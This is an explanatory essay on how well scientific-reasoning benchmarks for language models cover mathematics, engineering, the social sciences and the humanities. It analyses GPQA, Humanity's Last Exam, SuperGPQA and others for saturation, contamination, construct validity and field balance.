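# Which fields scientific reasoning benchmarks for language models leave out, and why it matters

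## What is a scientific reasoning benchmark, and when does it cover a field?

A scientific reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare how well language models work through scientific problems. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release new models, and people consult these scores when choosing a model. The European Union's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk, as Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025).

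Most questions in these benchmarks come from mathematics, physics and chemistry. Few come from engineering, the social sciences or the humanities, although research funders use "science" in a broad sense that includes all three. How much this imbalance matters depends on what people infer from a score, which depends on how the score is produced.

### From item to headline score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. In a typical physics item from *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), the model must find the pressure, in atmospheres, of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas that fill 49.2 litres at 300 kelvin. The solver recalls the gas law PV = nRT, puts in the numbers (2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 ÷ 49.2) and gets 1.0. That single reference answer is the answer key. A program extracts the final number from the model's reply and, under IsoSci's rule for numerical answers, accepts anything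 within 2 percent of the key. The program doesn't check the working, so it also accepts a correct number reached through faulty reasoning. It can reject sound answers too. When Abdaljalil and colleagues checked 50 chemistry responses by hand, they found three that it had marked wrong only because of rounding conventions.

A sociology item, invented here for illustration, might describe a city where pupils at schools with uniforms attend more regularly than pupils at schools without them, and an official who concludes that uniforms improve attendance. The item asks for two other explanations and a description of data that would tell them apart. A good answer might say that richer families choose schools with uniforms, or that strict head teachers both impose uniforms and chase truants. It might propose following schools that changed their policy, or comparing siblings. No answer key can list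 every good answer, so the item comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with points. The rubric might give one point for each explanation that would produce the pattern even if uniforms had no effect, and two points for data that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. A human expert or a model judge then decides whether an answer meets the criteria. A model judge is a second language model that grades the first one's work, and it makes errors of its own.

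Items with an answer key are far more common than items without one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3 percent scored at least some items by exact match against a key. Only 17.1 percent used a model judge for any of their scoring, and 13.0 percent used human ratings.

Writing benchmark items takes specialist labour, however the answers are marked. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a procedure in which a specialist in the subject writes multiple-choice items and labels each one as a test of knowledge or of reasoning. Two other experts check the items against fixed criteria and send back the ones that fail. A model gets 1 for the right option and 0 for anything else. The headline score is the average of such marks over the whole benchmark, and it is usually the only number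 that appears in a press release.

### When a score stops being informative

A headline score helps with comparison only while models differ on it. Saturation is the state in which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into an index. They take the gap Δ between the best score and the fifth-best, divide it by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of that length), and compute

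S = exp(−(Δ / SE)²),

which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise. On this measure 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, the range they call high or very high saturation.

That count is less certain than it looks. To keep a few very large tests from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n items as if it had only √n. For a 400-item test on which the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth-best 93, this gives an index of 0.93, whereas using all 400 items gives 0.24. When they recalculated the index across their sample using the full item counts, only 18.3 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same band, though the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The index is also high when the leading models all do equally badly, which they call stagnation. Saturation can also be good news, because if the test was sound, the models have mastered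 the task.

Contamination is a different problem, in which test items leak into the text that a model learns from. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes, including blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, scraped copies of the benchmark's files, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Paraphrased and translated items also count as contamination. If a model has stored the gas question and its answer, the question tests memory, regardless of what its author meant to test.

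*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides quite direct evidence of this. It tested four public base models (models at the stage before developers tune them to follow instructions) by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other items from the same tests, including options and correct answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 34.6 percent of the main set of GPQA, a collection of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The other three reproduced none of it. When leaked items earned no credit, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This adjustment removes credit for items the model might have solved anyway, but its matching rule also doesn't count paraphrased items as leaks.

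Some benchmark makers attach a canary string to every item, a distinctive run of characters that anyone can later search for in training data. This helps detect leaks but doesn't prevent them.

### Construct validity

A benchmark that is neither saturated nor contaminated may still fail to measure what its name suggests. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly, so every test of them is a proxy. Scientific reasoning can't be observed directly either, so benchmarks for it are also proxies.

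Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into the phenomenon it is supposed to measure, the task used to measure it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The task can fail to represent the phenomenon, and the metric can fail to capture performance on the task. For instance, if a benchmark borrows its questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score won't predict how well a model handles harder numbers.

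Of the 445 articles in the review, 78.2 percent defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A more serious limit for identifying missing fields is that Bean and colleagues searched six conferences in machine learning and language processing, so they would have missed a benchmark that archaeologists or civil engineers published in their own journals.

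Validity also depends on the claim a score is used to support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is decent evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a good mark on multiple-choice exam questions is taken as evidence of doctor-level expertise. Reuel makes the same complaint about GPQA, whose 448 multiple-choice questions cover three sciences and which developers report as "graduate level reasoning". GPQA may be a perfectly good test of difficult questions in those three sciences, but the label is too broad for what it tests.

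The word "reasoning" in a benchmark's title is weak evidence about its contents. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities and the tests measured them separately, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but they did not. In a subset of tests labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label. Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities, because some models are better than others at nearly everything, which would make all the rankings more alike, and the study did not correct for this.

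### Three ways to count coverage

Coverage, one part of a benchmark's validity, is how well its items represent the fields, and the kinds of reasoning within them, that its name or users claim it tests. Psychologists call the underlying idea content validity. *BenchBrowser* (2026) applied this idea to a database of 70,000 benchmark examples and found that, for most abilities, some facets were heavily over-represented and others were nearly absent.

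Whether benchmarks cover a field depends on what one counts. The crudest measure is the number of benchmarks for the field. It shows whether anyone has built a test, but a field may have a dozen benchmarks that no developer reports. A second measure is the field's share of the items in a given benchmark. A third is its weight in the headline score, which equals its share of items only if every item counts equally.

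Benchmarks usually count every item equally, which gives a question-weighted score. A field-weighted score instead averages the items within each field, then averages the field scores. An invented benchmark of 125 items shows how much the two scores can differ.

| | Physics (100 items) | Biology (20 items) | Sociology (5 items) | Question-weighted score | Field-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
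| Model A | 90 right | 16 right | 2 right | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 85 right | 17 right | 4 right | 84.8% | 83.3% |

Model A wins on the usual score but loses badly on the field-weighted score. Sociology supplies 4 percent of the items, and it carries 4 percent of the weight in the usual score and a third in the field-weighted one. Most of the reversal comes from two sociology questions. Field-weighting makes a neglected field count for more, but it also amplifies the noise in that field's results, so it is no substitute for writing more items.

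Pooling several benchmarks creates the same problem, but makes it harder to see. Abdaljalil and colleagues combined biology results from several tests, weighting every record equally, and point out that MMLU-STEM supplied 250 biology items while GPQA supplied 19. A biology score pooled this way mostly measures performance on the larger test.

### Kinds of reasoning

All three counts depend only on whether an item belongs to a field. A fourth dimension of coverage is what the item requires the solver to do.

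| Kind of reasoning | An example |
|---|---|
| Recall | Name the element that causes a certain poisoning in livestock |
| Calculation | Find the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature |
| Experimental design | Choose the controls for a test of whether a gene affects growth |
| Causal inference | Decide whether uniforms explain better attendance |
| Design under constraints | Plan a footbridge for a given span, load and budget |
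| Interpretation | Argue what the authors of a treaty meant by an ambiguous clause |

These kinds of reasoning occur across fields. To separate reasoning from knowledge, Abdaljalil and colleagues built IsoSci from pairs of items that share a solution procedure but differ in subject. They pair the gas question with a chemistry question about the acidity of a weak acid. The formula is different, but the solver again recalls it, substitutes values and computes the answer. Adding the chemistry question to a benchmark would add a field but no new kind of reasoning. That serves IsoSci's purpose, but it would be a weakness in a benchmark that people cite for its breadth.

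A test can also include a subject without testing its reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reports that knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests contain many items that a model can answer from a stored definition, and gives the example of a question about the fallacy *argumentum ad ignorantiam* (treating a claim as true because nobody has disproved it). A model could know the name of the fallacy and still fail to recognize it in a paragraph of prose.

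Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks and classified only 32.8 percent as reasoning-heavy. The livestock question in the table is one of the knowledge items. In one of the reasoning items, a mechanic repairing a tractor becomes short of breath, with constricted pupils and wheezing lungs, and the solver has to work out what is wrong with him before choosing a treatment. The boundary between the two categories is fuzzy. The classifier agreed with expert labels 81 percent of the time, about as often as a medical expert did, and a crude rule based only on question length reached 72 percent. Even with a generous allowance for error, reasoning questions would be a minority in these benchmarks, which people routinely cite as tests of medical reasoning.

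It is not always clear from reading an item whether it tests prior knowledge or reasoning from data. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) replaced identifying names in life-science tasks with meaningless tokens and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. One task asked for the gene behind a trait and provided little beyond a name and a list of candidates. Accuracy on it fell from 74.2 percent to 8.2 percent, roughly chance. In a small set of tasks that included the biological sequences, hiding the names did not lower accuracy. The drop on the gene task shows that it depends on what a model already knows about a name, so a high score is weak evidence of reasoning from data. It does not prove cheating, because a geneticist couldn't do the task without the names either.

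### The list of fields decides which gaps appear

Measuring coverage requires a list of fields, and the count can only reveal shortages in fields on that list. For example, someone who counts questions in IsoSci's four domains (physics, chemistry, biology and earth science) can find that earth science has too few, but not that history is missing.

One of the broader lists of research fields in use comes from the European Research Council (ERC), a public funder that divides grant applications among panels of reviewers. Its 2026 Advanced Grants have 28 panels: 11 in the physical sciences and engineering, 9 in the life sciences, and 8 in the social sciences and humanities (ERC, 2026). *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) searched for reasoning models, training data and benchmarks in each panel. Its measure of benchmark coverage is a crude count of papers, and all panels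 with more than six get the same top mark. The count does, however, show which panels have no benchmark papers.

The panels exist to organise peer review, and their boundaries reflect that purpose. Mathematics is one panel of 28, so a score that weighted all panels equally would give it under 4 percent, which many mathematicians would find absurd. The list also changes. An earlier ERC version had 25 panels, 6 of them (24 percent) in the social sciences and humanities, and that domain now has 29 percent of the panels. A benchmark that matched the old proportions would now look slightly short of questions in that domain, even if its content had not changed.

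Coarse panels can also hide gaps. Sociology shares the panel "The Social World and its Interactions" with social psychology, education and communication studies, so a single benchmark about teaching would be enough to mark the panel as covered, even if sociology had none.

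## Which fields do existing benchmarks leave out?

Five prominent tests of scientific ability differ in the fields they cover. GPQA's 448 questions and OpenAI's FrontierScience cover only biology, physics and chemistry. *SciEvalKit* (2025), maintained by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, combines existing benchmarks into a suite for "scientific general intelligence". Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti et al., *Nature*, 2026) has 2,500 questions from specialists in many academic subjects. *SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P and ByteDance, has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate subfields.

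| | Natural sciences, mathematics and medicine | Computer science | Engineering | Social sciences and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FrontierScience | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *SciEvalKit* | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 68% | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| *SuperGPQA* | 47% | No separate figure | 30% | 20% |

The rows for the two largest tests don't add up to 100 because both contain other material, such as agriculture and military science in SuperGPQA. The last column includes law, education and management, which some universities would classify differently.

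GPQA, FrontierScience and SciEvalKit leave out the social sciences and humanities. They also leave out engineering, although one of SciEvalKit's benchmarks covers materials science, which borders on it. The omissions are obvious in GPQA and FrontierScience, which have only three subjects each. SciEvalKit covers more, including earth science, astronomy and materials science, which many tests ignore, and it describes its scope as "the full landscape of natural sciences". But it is meant to test "scientific general intelligence", and without economics, psychology or engineering it covers much less than a research funder would call science.

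SciEvalKit is also an exception to the usual dominance of mathematics, physics and chemistry, and mathematics isn't one of its domains. Of the 23 benchmarks in its overview, eight belong to the life sciences, four to earth science, three each to chemistry and physics, and one each to materials science and astronomy. The other three mix subjects.

Humanity's Last Exam covers the widest range of subjects of the tests that developers routinely report, but 41 percent of its questions, or about 1,025, are in mathematics. Biology and medicine together make up 11 percent, computer science 10, physics 9, chemistry 7 and engineering 4, or about 100 questions. The humanities and social sciences, including history, law, economics, philosophy and sociology, together make up 9 percent, or about 225 questions, roughly as many as physics alone. A model could get every question in engineering, the humanities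 and the social sciences wrong and still score 87 percent.

### Inside the largest test

SuperGPQA is the best evidence that a general benchmark can include the neglected fields. It was designed to cover specialised subjects that other tests skip, such as light industry and agriculture, and it reports at least 50 questions for each of its 285 subfields. But science, engineering and medicine still account for 77.2 percent of the questions, an imbalance that arose during collection and checking.

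Its published table of disciplines gives the wrong number of questions for economics. The table lists 314, but the other twelve disciplines add up to 25,656, so economics must have 873 for the total to come to 26,529. The printed figure understates the economics count by almost two thirds. It looks like a copying error, because 314 also appears in the next column as the length of the longest economics question.

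The same table gives the share of questions that require calculation and the average question length in tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text.

| Discipline in *SuperGPQA* | Questions | Share of test | Average question length | Average answer length | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 37.1% | 70 tokens | 17 tokens | 66% |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 29.7% | 67 | 14 | 55% |
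| Medicine | 2,755 | 10.4% | 39 | 8 | 3% |
| Literature | 1,676 | 6.3% | 36 | 7 | 1% |
| Economics | 873 | 3.3% | 36 | 8 | 21% |
| History | 674 | 2.5% | 28 | 5 | 1% |
| Law | 656 | 2.5% | 66 | 12 | under 1% |
| Philosophy | 347 | 1.3% | 45 | 9 | under 1% |
| Sociology | 143 | 0.5% | 25 | 7 | 2% |

Sociology is the smallest of the thirteen disciplines, with 143 questions. If a model went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right, its headline score would rise by about half a point. If the score weighted all disciplines equally, it would rise by 7.7 points. With so few questions, a sociology score near 50 percent also has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction, so the test can separate a strong model from a weak one but not two models of similar strength.

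The form of the history and literature questions is a bigger problem than their number. History questions average 28 tokens, perhaps twenty words, and the solver picks from nearly ten options of about five tokens each. That is enough to ask who signed a treaty, but hardly enough to present two conflicting accounts of why they signed it. Length is only a rough guide, since a short question can be hard to reason through, but a question that provides no document or context can't test how well the solver reads documents in context. The law questions are more than twice as long as the history ones, which is consistent with describing a case before asking about it.

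Engineering, by contrast, has plenty of questions, and more than half of them call for calculation. But the format excludes design problems, in which the solver has to produce something that meets several requirements at once.

### How many benchmarks does each discipline have?

General tests are only part of the supply. A field that GPQA ignores may have specialised benchmarks of its own, and Ferdinan and colleagues tried to find them for all 28 ERC disciplines. They rated each discipline on what they call its maturity of evaluation. First they counted the papers that introduced a new benchmark for the discipline, and the papers that introduced a new reasoning model specialised in it. Then they turned each count into a coefficient C, which is 0 for no papers, 1 for one to three, 2 for four to six and 3 for more than six. The maturity of evaluation (ME) is the average of the two coefficients:

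ME = (C_models + C_benchmarks) / 2

The score runs from 0 to 3. The social sciences and humanities averaged 1.6, the life sciences 2.11, and the physical sciences and engineering 2.32. Counting only publicly available resources lowered these averages to 1.5, 1.89 and 2.18.

Half of each score is based on specialised models rather than benchmarks, so these numbers don't by themselves show a shortage of benchmarks in the social sciences and humanities. For the discipline "Studies of Cultures and Arts", which includes social anthropology, Ferdinan and colleagues found more than six benchmarks, enough for the top coefficient of 3. They found no specialised models, so the coefficient for models is 0 and the discipline scores 1.5. A discipline with one benchmark and four specialised models would get the same score.

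Ferdinan and colleagues included models because they wanted to know where researchers have the resources to build and use reasoning models for their own discipline, and an existing specialised model is one such resource. But specialised models are irrelevant to the question of which fields go untested, because a general model can be tested on anthropology even if no anthropology model exists.

Three of the eight disciplines in the social sciences and humanities have no specialised model: the one for cultures and arts, the one that contains sociology and education, and the one for archaeology and history. Without one, none of them can score above 1.5, however many benchmarks they have. Publishing one for each would raise the average for the whole domain from 1.6 to about 1.8, which would close more than a third of the gap to the life sciences without any new test questions.

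The formula also caps scores, so mathematics can't score higher than a discipline with seven benchmarks and seven models. The averages therefore probably understate the lead of the fields with the most benchmarks and models. The physical sciences may well have more benchmarks than the humanities, but the difference between their averages (2.32 and 1.6) doesn't measure how many more.

Counting benchmarks would avoid the formula's problems, but we would still learn little about what they test. Ferdinan and colleagues highlight six benchmarks for cultures and arts. GODBench is about writing witty, resonant comments on videos. WinoIdentity uses 245,700 prompts to check whether details such as race or disability distort a model's judgement of whom a pronoun refers to. HSO-Bench has models assess historical oppression according to set rules. The others deal with art criticism, music theory and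 intangible cultural heritage. Some of these are serious tests of cultural knowledge, but none has a model work out from an anthropologist's field notes what people were doing and why, so a discipline can get the top mark for benchmarks even when they don't test its central method.

The search may have missed some benchmarks. Ferdinan and colleagues looked for papers containing "reasoning", "language model" and a keyword from the discipline. They could easily have missed a benchmark of historical source criticism if its authors called the skill "interpretation" or "analysis", as historians often do.

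### What counts as a social science benchmark

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks by what they test. Its table for the humanities and social sciences lists 22 representative benchmarks. Its table for the natural sciences lists 13 in mathematics, eight each in physics and biology, and seven in chemistry. By this count, the social sciences look reasonably well supplied, with more benchmarks than mathematics.

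The 22 benchmarks cover only five subjects: law (seven), intellectual property (five), psychology (five), finance (three) and education (two). Although the heading includes the humanities, the table has no benchmark devoted to history, literature or philosophy. It also has none for sociology, political science or anthropology. Such tests may still exist, since the survey selects representative examples. For instance, it lists finance benchmarks but none for economics, while Ferdinan and colleagues name two: EconNLI, on causal relations between economic events, and STEER-ME, on microeconomics.

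Most of the 22 test professional work, and few have much to do with social research. The intellectual property benchmarks include drafting patents and answering questions from patent bar exams. Among the legal benchmarks, LegalBench alone has 91,206 items, more than three times as many as SuperGPQA. At least four of the seven legal benchmarks concern Chinese law, and another concerns Korean law. Because law differs from country to country, a good result on one of them is weak evidence about legal reasoning elsewhere. Ni and colleagues note the lack of tests that compare legal systems.

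None of the five psychology benchmarks, as the survey describes them, is about designing an experiment or deciding what its results show, which is much of what research psychologists do. Two of them give models personality scales and similar instruments to describe the models' own apparent traits, so they don't test whether a model can reason like a psychologist. The other three draw on Chinese psychology exams and counselling.

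Education has a similar problem. E-Eval consists of questions from Chinese schools, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, so a model can do well on it without knowing anything about how pupils learn. EduBench comes closer, with teachers' tasks such as correcting a pupil's errors or preparing teaching material. But someone who studies education would also need to judge whether a teaching method works.

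Engineering benchmarks can also be labelled as belonging to other fields. FEABench tests whether a model can set up and solve engineering simulations, for example of heat stress in a structure. Ni and colleagues list it under physics, while Ferdinan and colleagues discuss it under mathematics, along with ControlBench, which covers control engineering. Someone who counted only the benchmarks labelled "engineering" would miss both. At least among specialised tests, part of engineering's apparent shortage therefore comes from how benchmarks are classified.

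### Two counts for agents

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use software to carry out tasks over many steps. Since these tasks usually resemble jobs, two research groups have compared them with classifications of work.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They sampled the larger ones, then used a language model to match each task to categories in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and compared the result with employment figures. Most of the benchmarking effort fell in the computer and mathematical category, which accounts for 7.6 percent of US jobs. Other kinds of work that people do largely on computers received very little attention:

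| Kind of work | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The small percentages are rough. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model on about 90 percent of them, so 0.3 percent is best read as "very few". But the errors would have to be far larger, and all in one direction, for legal work or engineering to be a major part of agent testing.

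Wang and colleagues also found this imbalance in the skills the tasks require. The benchmarks mostly test two skills, getting information and working with computers. These represent less than 5 percent of US employment when weighted by how much they matter in each occupation. The benchmarks rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

A science benchmark shouldn't divide its questions among fields in proportion to employment, because physics and sociology employ few people and would get hardly any questions. There is also an argument for testing programming heavily, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because software is useful in nearly every other field and a model that programs well can speed up work in all of them. The employment comparison is most informative about engineering, law and management, where agents are supposed to take over tasks that many people now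 do for a living. Coding scores are a poor substitute for testing those fields directly.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) made the other count while building Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They started from the same occupational database, removed work that people don't mainly do on a computer, and grouped the rest into subdomains. Adding a few newer kinds of work brought the total to 55. They found that 16 major earlier benchmarks together missed 13 of these subdomains.

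| Benchmark | Subdomains reached, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20 |
| GDPval, a test of professional tasks | 16 |
| GPQA | 8 |
| SWE-bench, a test of fixing software | 5 |

Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, which is unsurprising because Sun and colleagues wrote the list and then collected tasks to fill it. A different list would give different results. For example, GDPval covers 47.8 percent of work domains under the classification that Wang and colleagues used, but 29 percent under Sun and colleagues' classification.

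Thirteen is probably too low a count of the subdomains whose work nobody has tested properly. GPQA covers three sciences but is counted as covering eight subdomains of professional work. Its questions may well touch on knowledge that people use in those subdomains, but answering a multiple-choice question about proteins is very different from designing a protein. Sun and colleagues themselves note that exam-style tests show what a model knows but not what it can do. If a subdomain counted as covered only when a benchmark included its actual work, the number missing would be higher. Limiting the count to computer-based work also lowers it, because this excludes fieldwork, laboratory work and work on construction sites.

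### A verdict for each field

The counts suggest three kinds of gap. A field is absent from a group of tests if nothing in the group is devoted to it. It is thin if it has some questions, but too few to compare models reliably or to represent the field's main topics. It is narrowly tested if it has many questions, but nearly all of them require the same kind of work.

| Field | What exists | Verdict |
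|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry | 57% of Humanity's Last Exam; 28 benchmarks listed by Ni and colleagues | Well covered |
| Biology and medicine | Biology in all five general tests; the largest group in *SciEvalKit* | Well covered by number, with much recall in the medical tests |
| Earth science, astronomy, materials science | Six benchmarks in *SciEvalKit*; no place in GPQA or FrontierScience | Thin in general tests |
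| Computer science | 10% of Humanity's Last Exam; most agent testing | Narrowly tested, mainly through coding |
| Engineering | 30% of *SuperGPQA*; 4% of Humanity's Last Exam | Narrowly tested, mainly through calculation |
| Economics | 873 questions in *SuperGPQA*; a few specialised benchmarks | Thin |
| Law | 12 benchmarks, including intellectual property | Narrowly tested, mainly through national legal practice |
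| Psychology and education | Seven benchmarks | Narrowly tested, with little on research |
| Sociology | 143 questions in *SuperGPQA* | Thin |
| Political science, anthropology | Categories within law and sociology in *SuperGPQA*; no benchmark listed by Ni and colleagues | Thin in general tests, absent from the 22 specialised ones |
| History, literature, philosophy | 2,697 questions in *SuperGPQA* | Narrowly tested, mainly through short questions with one answer |

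Every field in the table appears in at least one benchmark. MMLU has separate subjects on government and politics and on US foreign policy. In *SuperGPQA*, political science is a field within law, and sociology includes a subfield for demography and anthropology. Its published results are broken down by subfield. There may also be specialised tests that neither survey lists. But a model's headline score alone doesn't show how it did in political science or anthropology.

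Different kinds of gaps also need different questions to fill them. Sociology needs more questions of almost any sort. History needs questions that supply evidence and ask for an argument, and wouldn't gain much from another thousand short ones. Engineering similarly needs design tasks. In research on automatic floor plans, which Ferdinan and colleagues file under cultures and arts, models draw single-storey homes. This work doesn't yet extend to commercial buildings, automatic checks against building codes, or buildings with several floors, which need stairs and lifts.

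Computer science may be the strangest omission, because it is among the most heavily tested fields, yet several science suites lack it. GPQA and FrontierScience leave it out. SciEvalKit tests code generation but treats programming as a skill that serves the natural sciences. Of its two coding benchmarks, AstroVisBench covers astronomy and SciCode covers several sciences. A model could therefore lead all three suites without having to prove that an algorithm is correct or work out how much longer a program will take when its input doubles.

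## Why do mathematics and physics dominate, and are the reasons good?

GPQA covers only three sciences by design. The broader tests were meant to include as many subjects as possible, but they are still imbalanced. Their rules about what a question must look like and how hard it must be are much easier to meet in some fields than in others.

### Short, checkable answers

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and their contributors built Humanity's Last Exam. About a quarter of the exam's questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short answer, which a model compares with the answer key. Every question must have one answer that specialists accept, and the rules prohibit open-ended questions and "subjective interpretations".

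There are good reasons for such a rule. Once specialists have agreed on an answer key, anyone can use it to test a new model cheaply, and two laboratories that test the same model should get about the same score.

But the rule affects contributors before they write anything. One of the exam's published examples gives a line from a Roman tombstone in Palmyrene, a form of Aramaic from Syria, and asks for a translation. The line matches one on the tombstone of Regina, found at South Shields in northern England. Her husband, Barates of Palmyra, had it carved beneath a Latin epitaph. A historian might want to ask why he added a line that hardly anyone nearby could read, and what it suggests about migrants on the Roman frontier. Good answers would draw on the stone and on other bilingual epitaphs, but they would differ, so the historian can't submit that question. The historian can submit the translation,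 which adds a classics question to the exam but doesn't test historical argument. The exam's guidelines give "precise historical details, trivia and local customs" as examples of suitable specialist topics.

*SuperGPQA* uses a language model to apply a similar rule. The model marks a candidate question as invalid if it would suit an essay better than multiple choice. It also looks for questions that ask for the "best" or "most likely" option, because a supposedly wrong option might be defensible. The worry is sensible, especially with nearly ten options per question, since each extra option could be a second good answer. But the filter is crude. Its instructions include, as an example of an invalid question, one about the most common viral cause of a type of blockage in the brain, which has a factual answer. And "which explanation is most likely, given this evidence?" is a normal question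 in history or epidemiology.

Calculation problems are much easier to include because annotators can create wrong options by changing a sign or rounding badly, and a wrong number is still wrong however many other options there are. The *SuperGPQA* team also told its experts to look first for worked examples in textbooks, then for calculation and reasoning problems on websites, and only then for ready-made multiple-choice questions.

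The demand for short answers therefore explains why some kinds of reasoning are missing, but it explains less well why fields are missing. Questions in sociology and law can also have one right answer. Examples are which of several conclusions a table of sociological data rules out, and whether a contract is valid under a rule given in the question.

### The claim that mathematics is general

The exam's organisers also say they emphasise mathematics, which supplies 41 percent of the questions, because its problems are meant to test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas". They don't test this claim in the paper.

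If the claim is true, it's a good reason to include plenty of mathematics, but not to include little else. Finding out whether a model's mathematical skill carries over to economics or history requires tests of economics and history.

### Difficulty filters

Before submitting a question to Humanity's Last Exam, contributors had to try it on several leading models. A question went to human reviewers only if the models failed, which for multiple choice meant doing worse on average than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and 2,500 of them ended up in the public exam.

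A filter like this delays saturation, but the ban on interpretation limits how historians can write questions hard enough to pass it. They can't ask for an argument, so they will often have to choose a more obscure fact, whereas a mathematician can make a problem harder by adding steps to the argument.

The filter can also favour bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question looks difficult. Human reviewers then have to catch the mistake.

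*SuperGPQA* shows how hard it is to compare difficulty across fields. It drew on a similar number of reference books for each of its 285 subfields but ended up with more questions in science and engineering. It attributes this surplus to its filters, reporting that those disciplines yielded more questions that were good and difficult enough.

That can only be part of the explanation, because the disciplines have very different numbers of subfields. The test divides science into about 70 subfields, history into three and sociology into two. That works out to an average of roughly 140 questions per subfield in science, 225 in history and 70 in sociology. These averages are only a rough guide to what the books yielded, because the team took some questions from existing datasets. Still, history has more questions per subfield than science, and most of the gap in totals was already in the list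 of subfields before the team used any books.

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how models perform in different disciplines, although they look worse for the humanities and social sciences. Annotators used expert judgement and model results to assign the labels, and rated 42.8 percent of science questions hard, against 0.7 percent (one question) in sociology.

| Discipline in *SuperGPQA* | Labelled hard | Labelled easy | Average score of the ten best models |
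|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 42.8% | 15.2% | 54.5% |
| Engineering | 31.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Law | 8.7% | 39.0% | 56.9% |
| Economics | 5.4% | 29.9% | 58.3% |
| Literature and arts | 0.7% | 69.7% | 46.9% |
| Sociology | 0.7% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| History | 0.4% | 72.8% | 48.3% |

History has the largest share of questions labelled easy, yet the ten best models scored lower there than in science. They scored lower still in literature and arts. Their sociology scores were slightly higher than their science scores, which fits the labels a little better, but the difference is much smaller than the labels would suggest.

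The "easy" and "hard" labels seem partly to reflect what older chat models found difficult. GPT-4o scored 56.8 percent on the easy questions and 23.5 percent on the hard ones. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 53.1 percent on the easy questions and 56.2 percent on the hard ones. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that questions labeled "hard" can stop being harder than the "easy" ones when models learn to calculate.

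Two of the test's published samples illustrate the same point. The "hard" one asks for the power that reaches a radio receiver 10 kilometres from a transmitter. An engineering student could answer it in a few minutes by recalling a standard formula and substituting the values. The "easy" one, which few people would find easy, asks which of four statements about dance are correct, including one about Korean court dance and one about the philosopher Arthur Danto. One statement that the answer key marks as correct dates the ballet *Sylvia* to the Paris Commune of 1871, but the ballet premiered in 1876.

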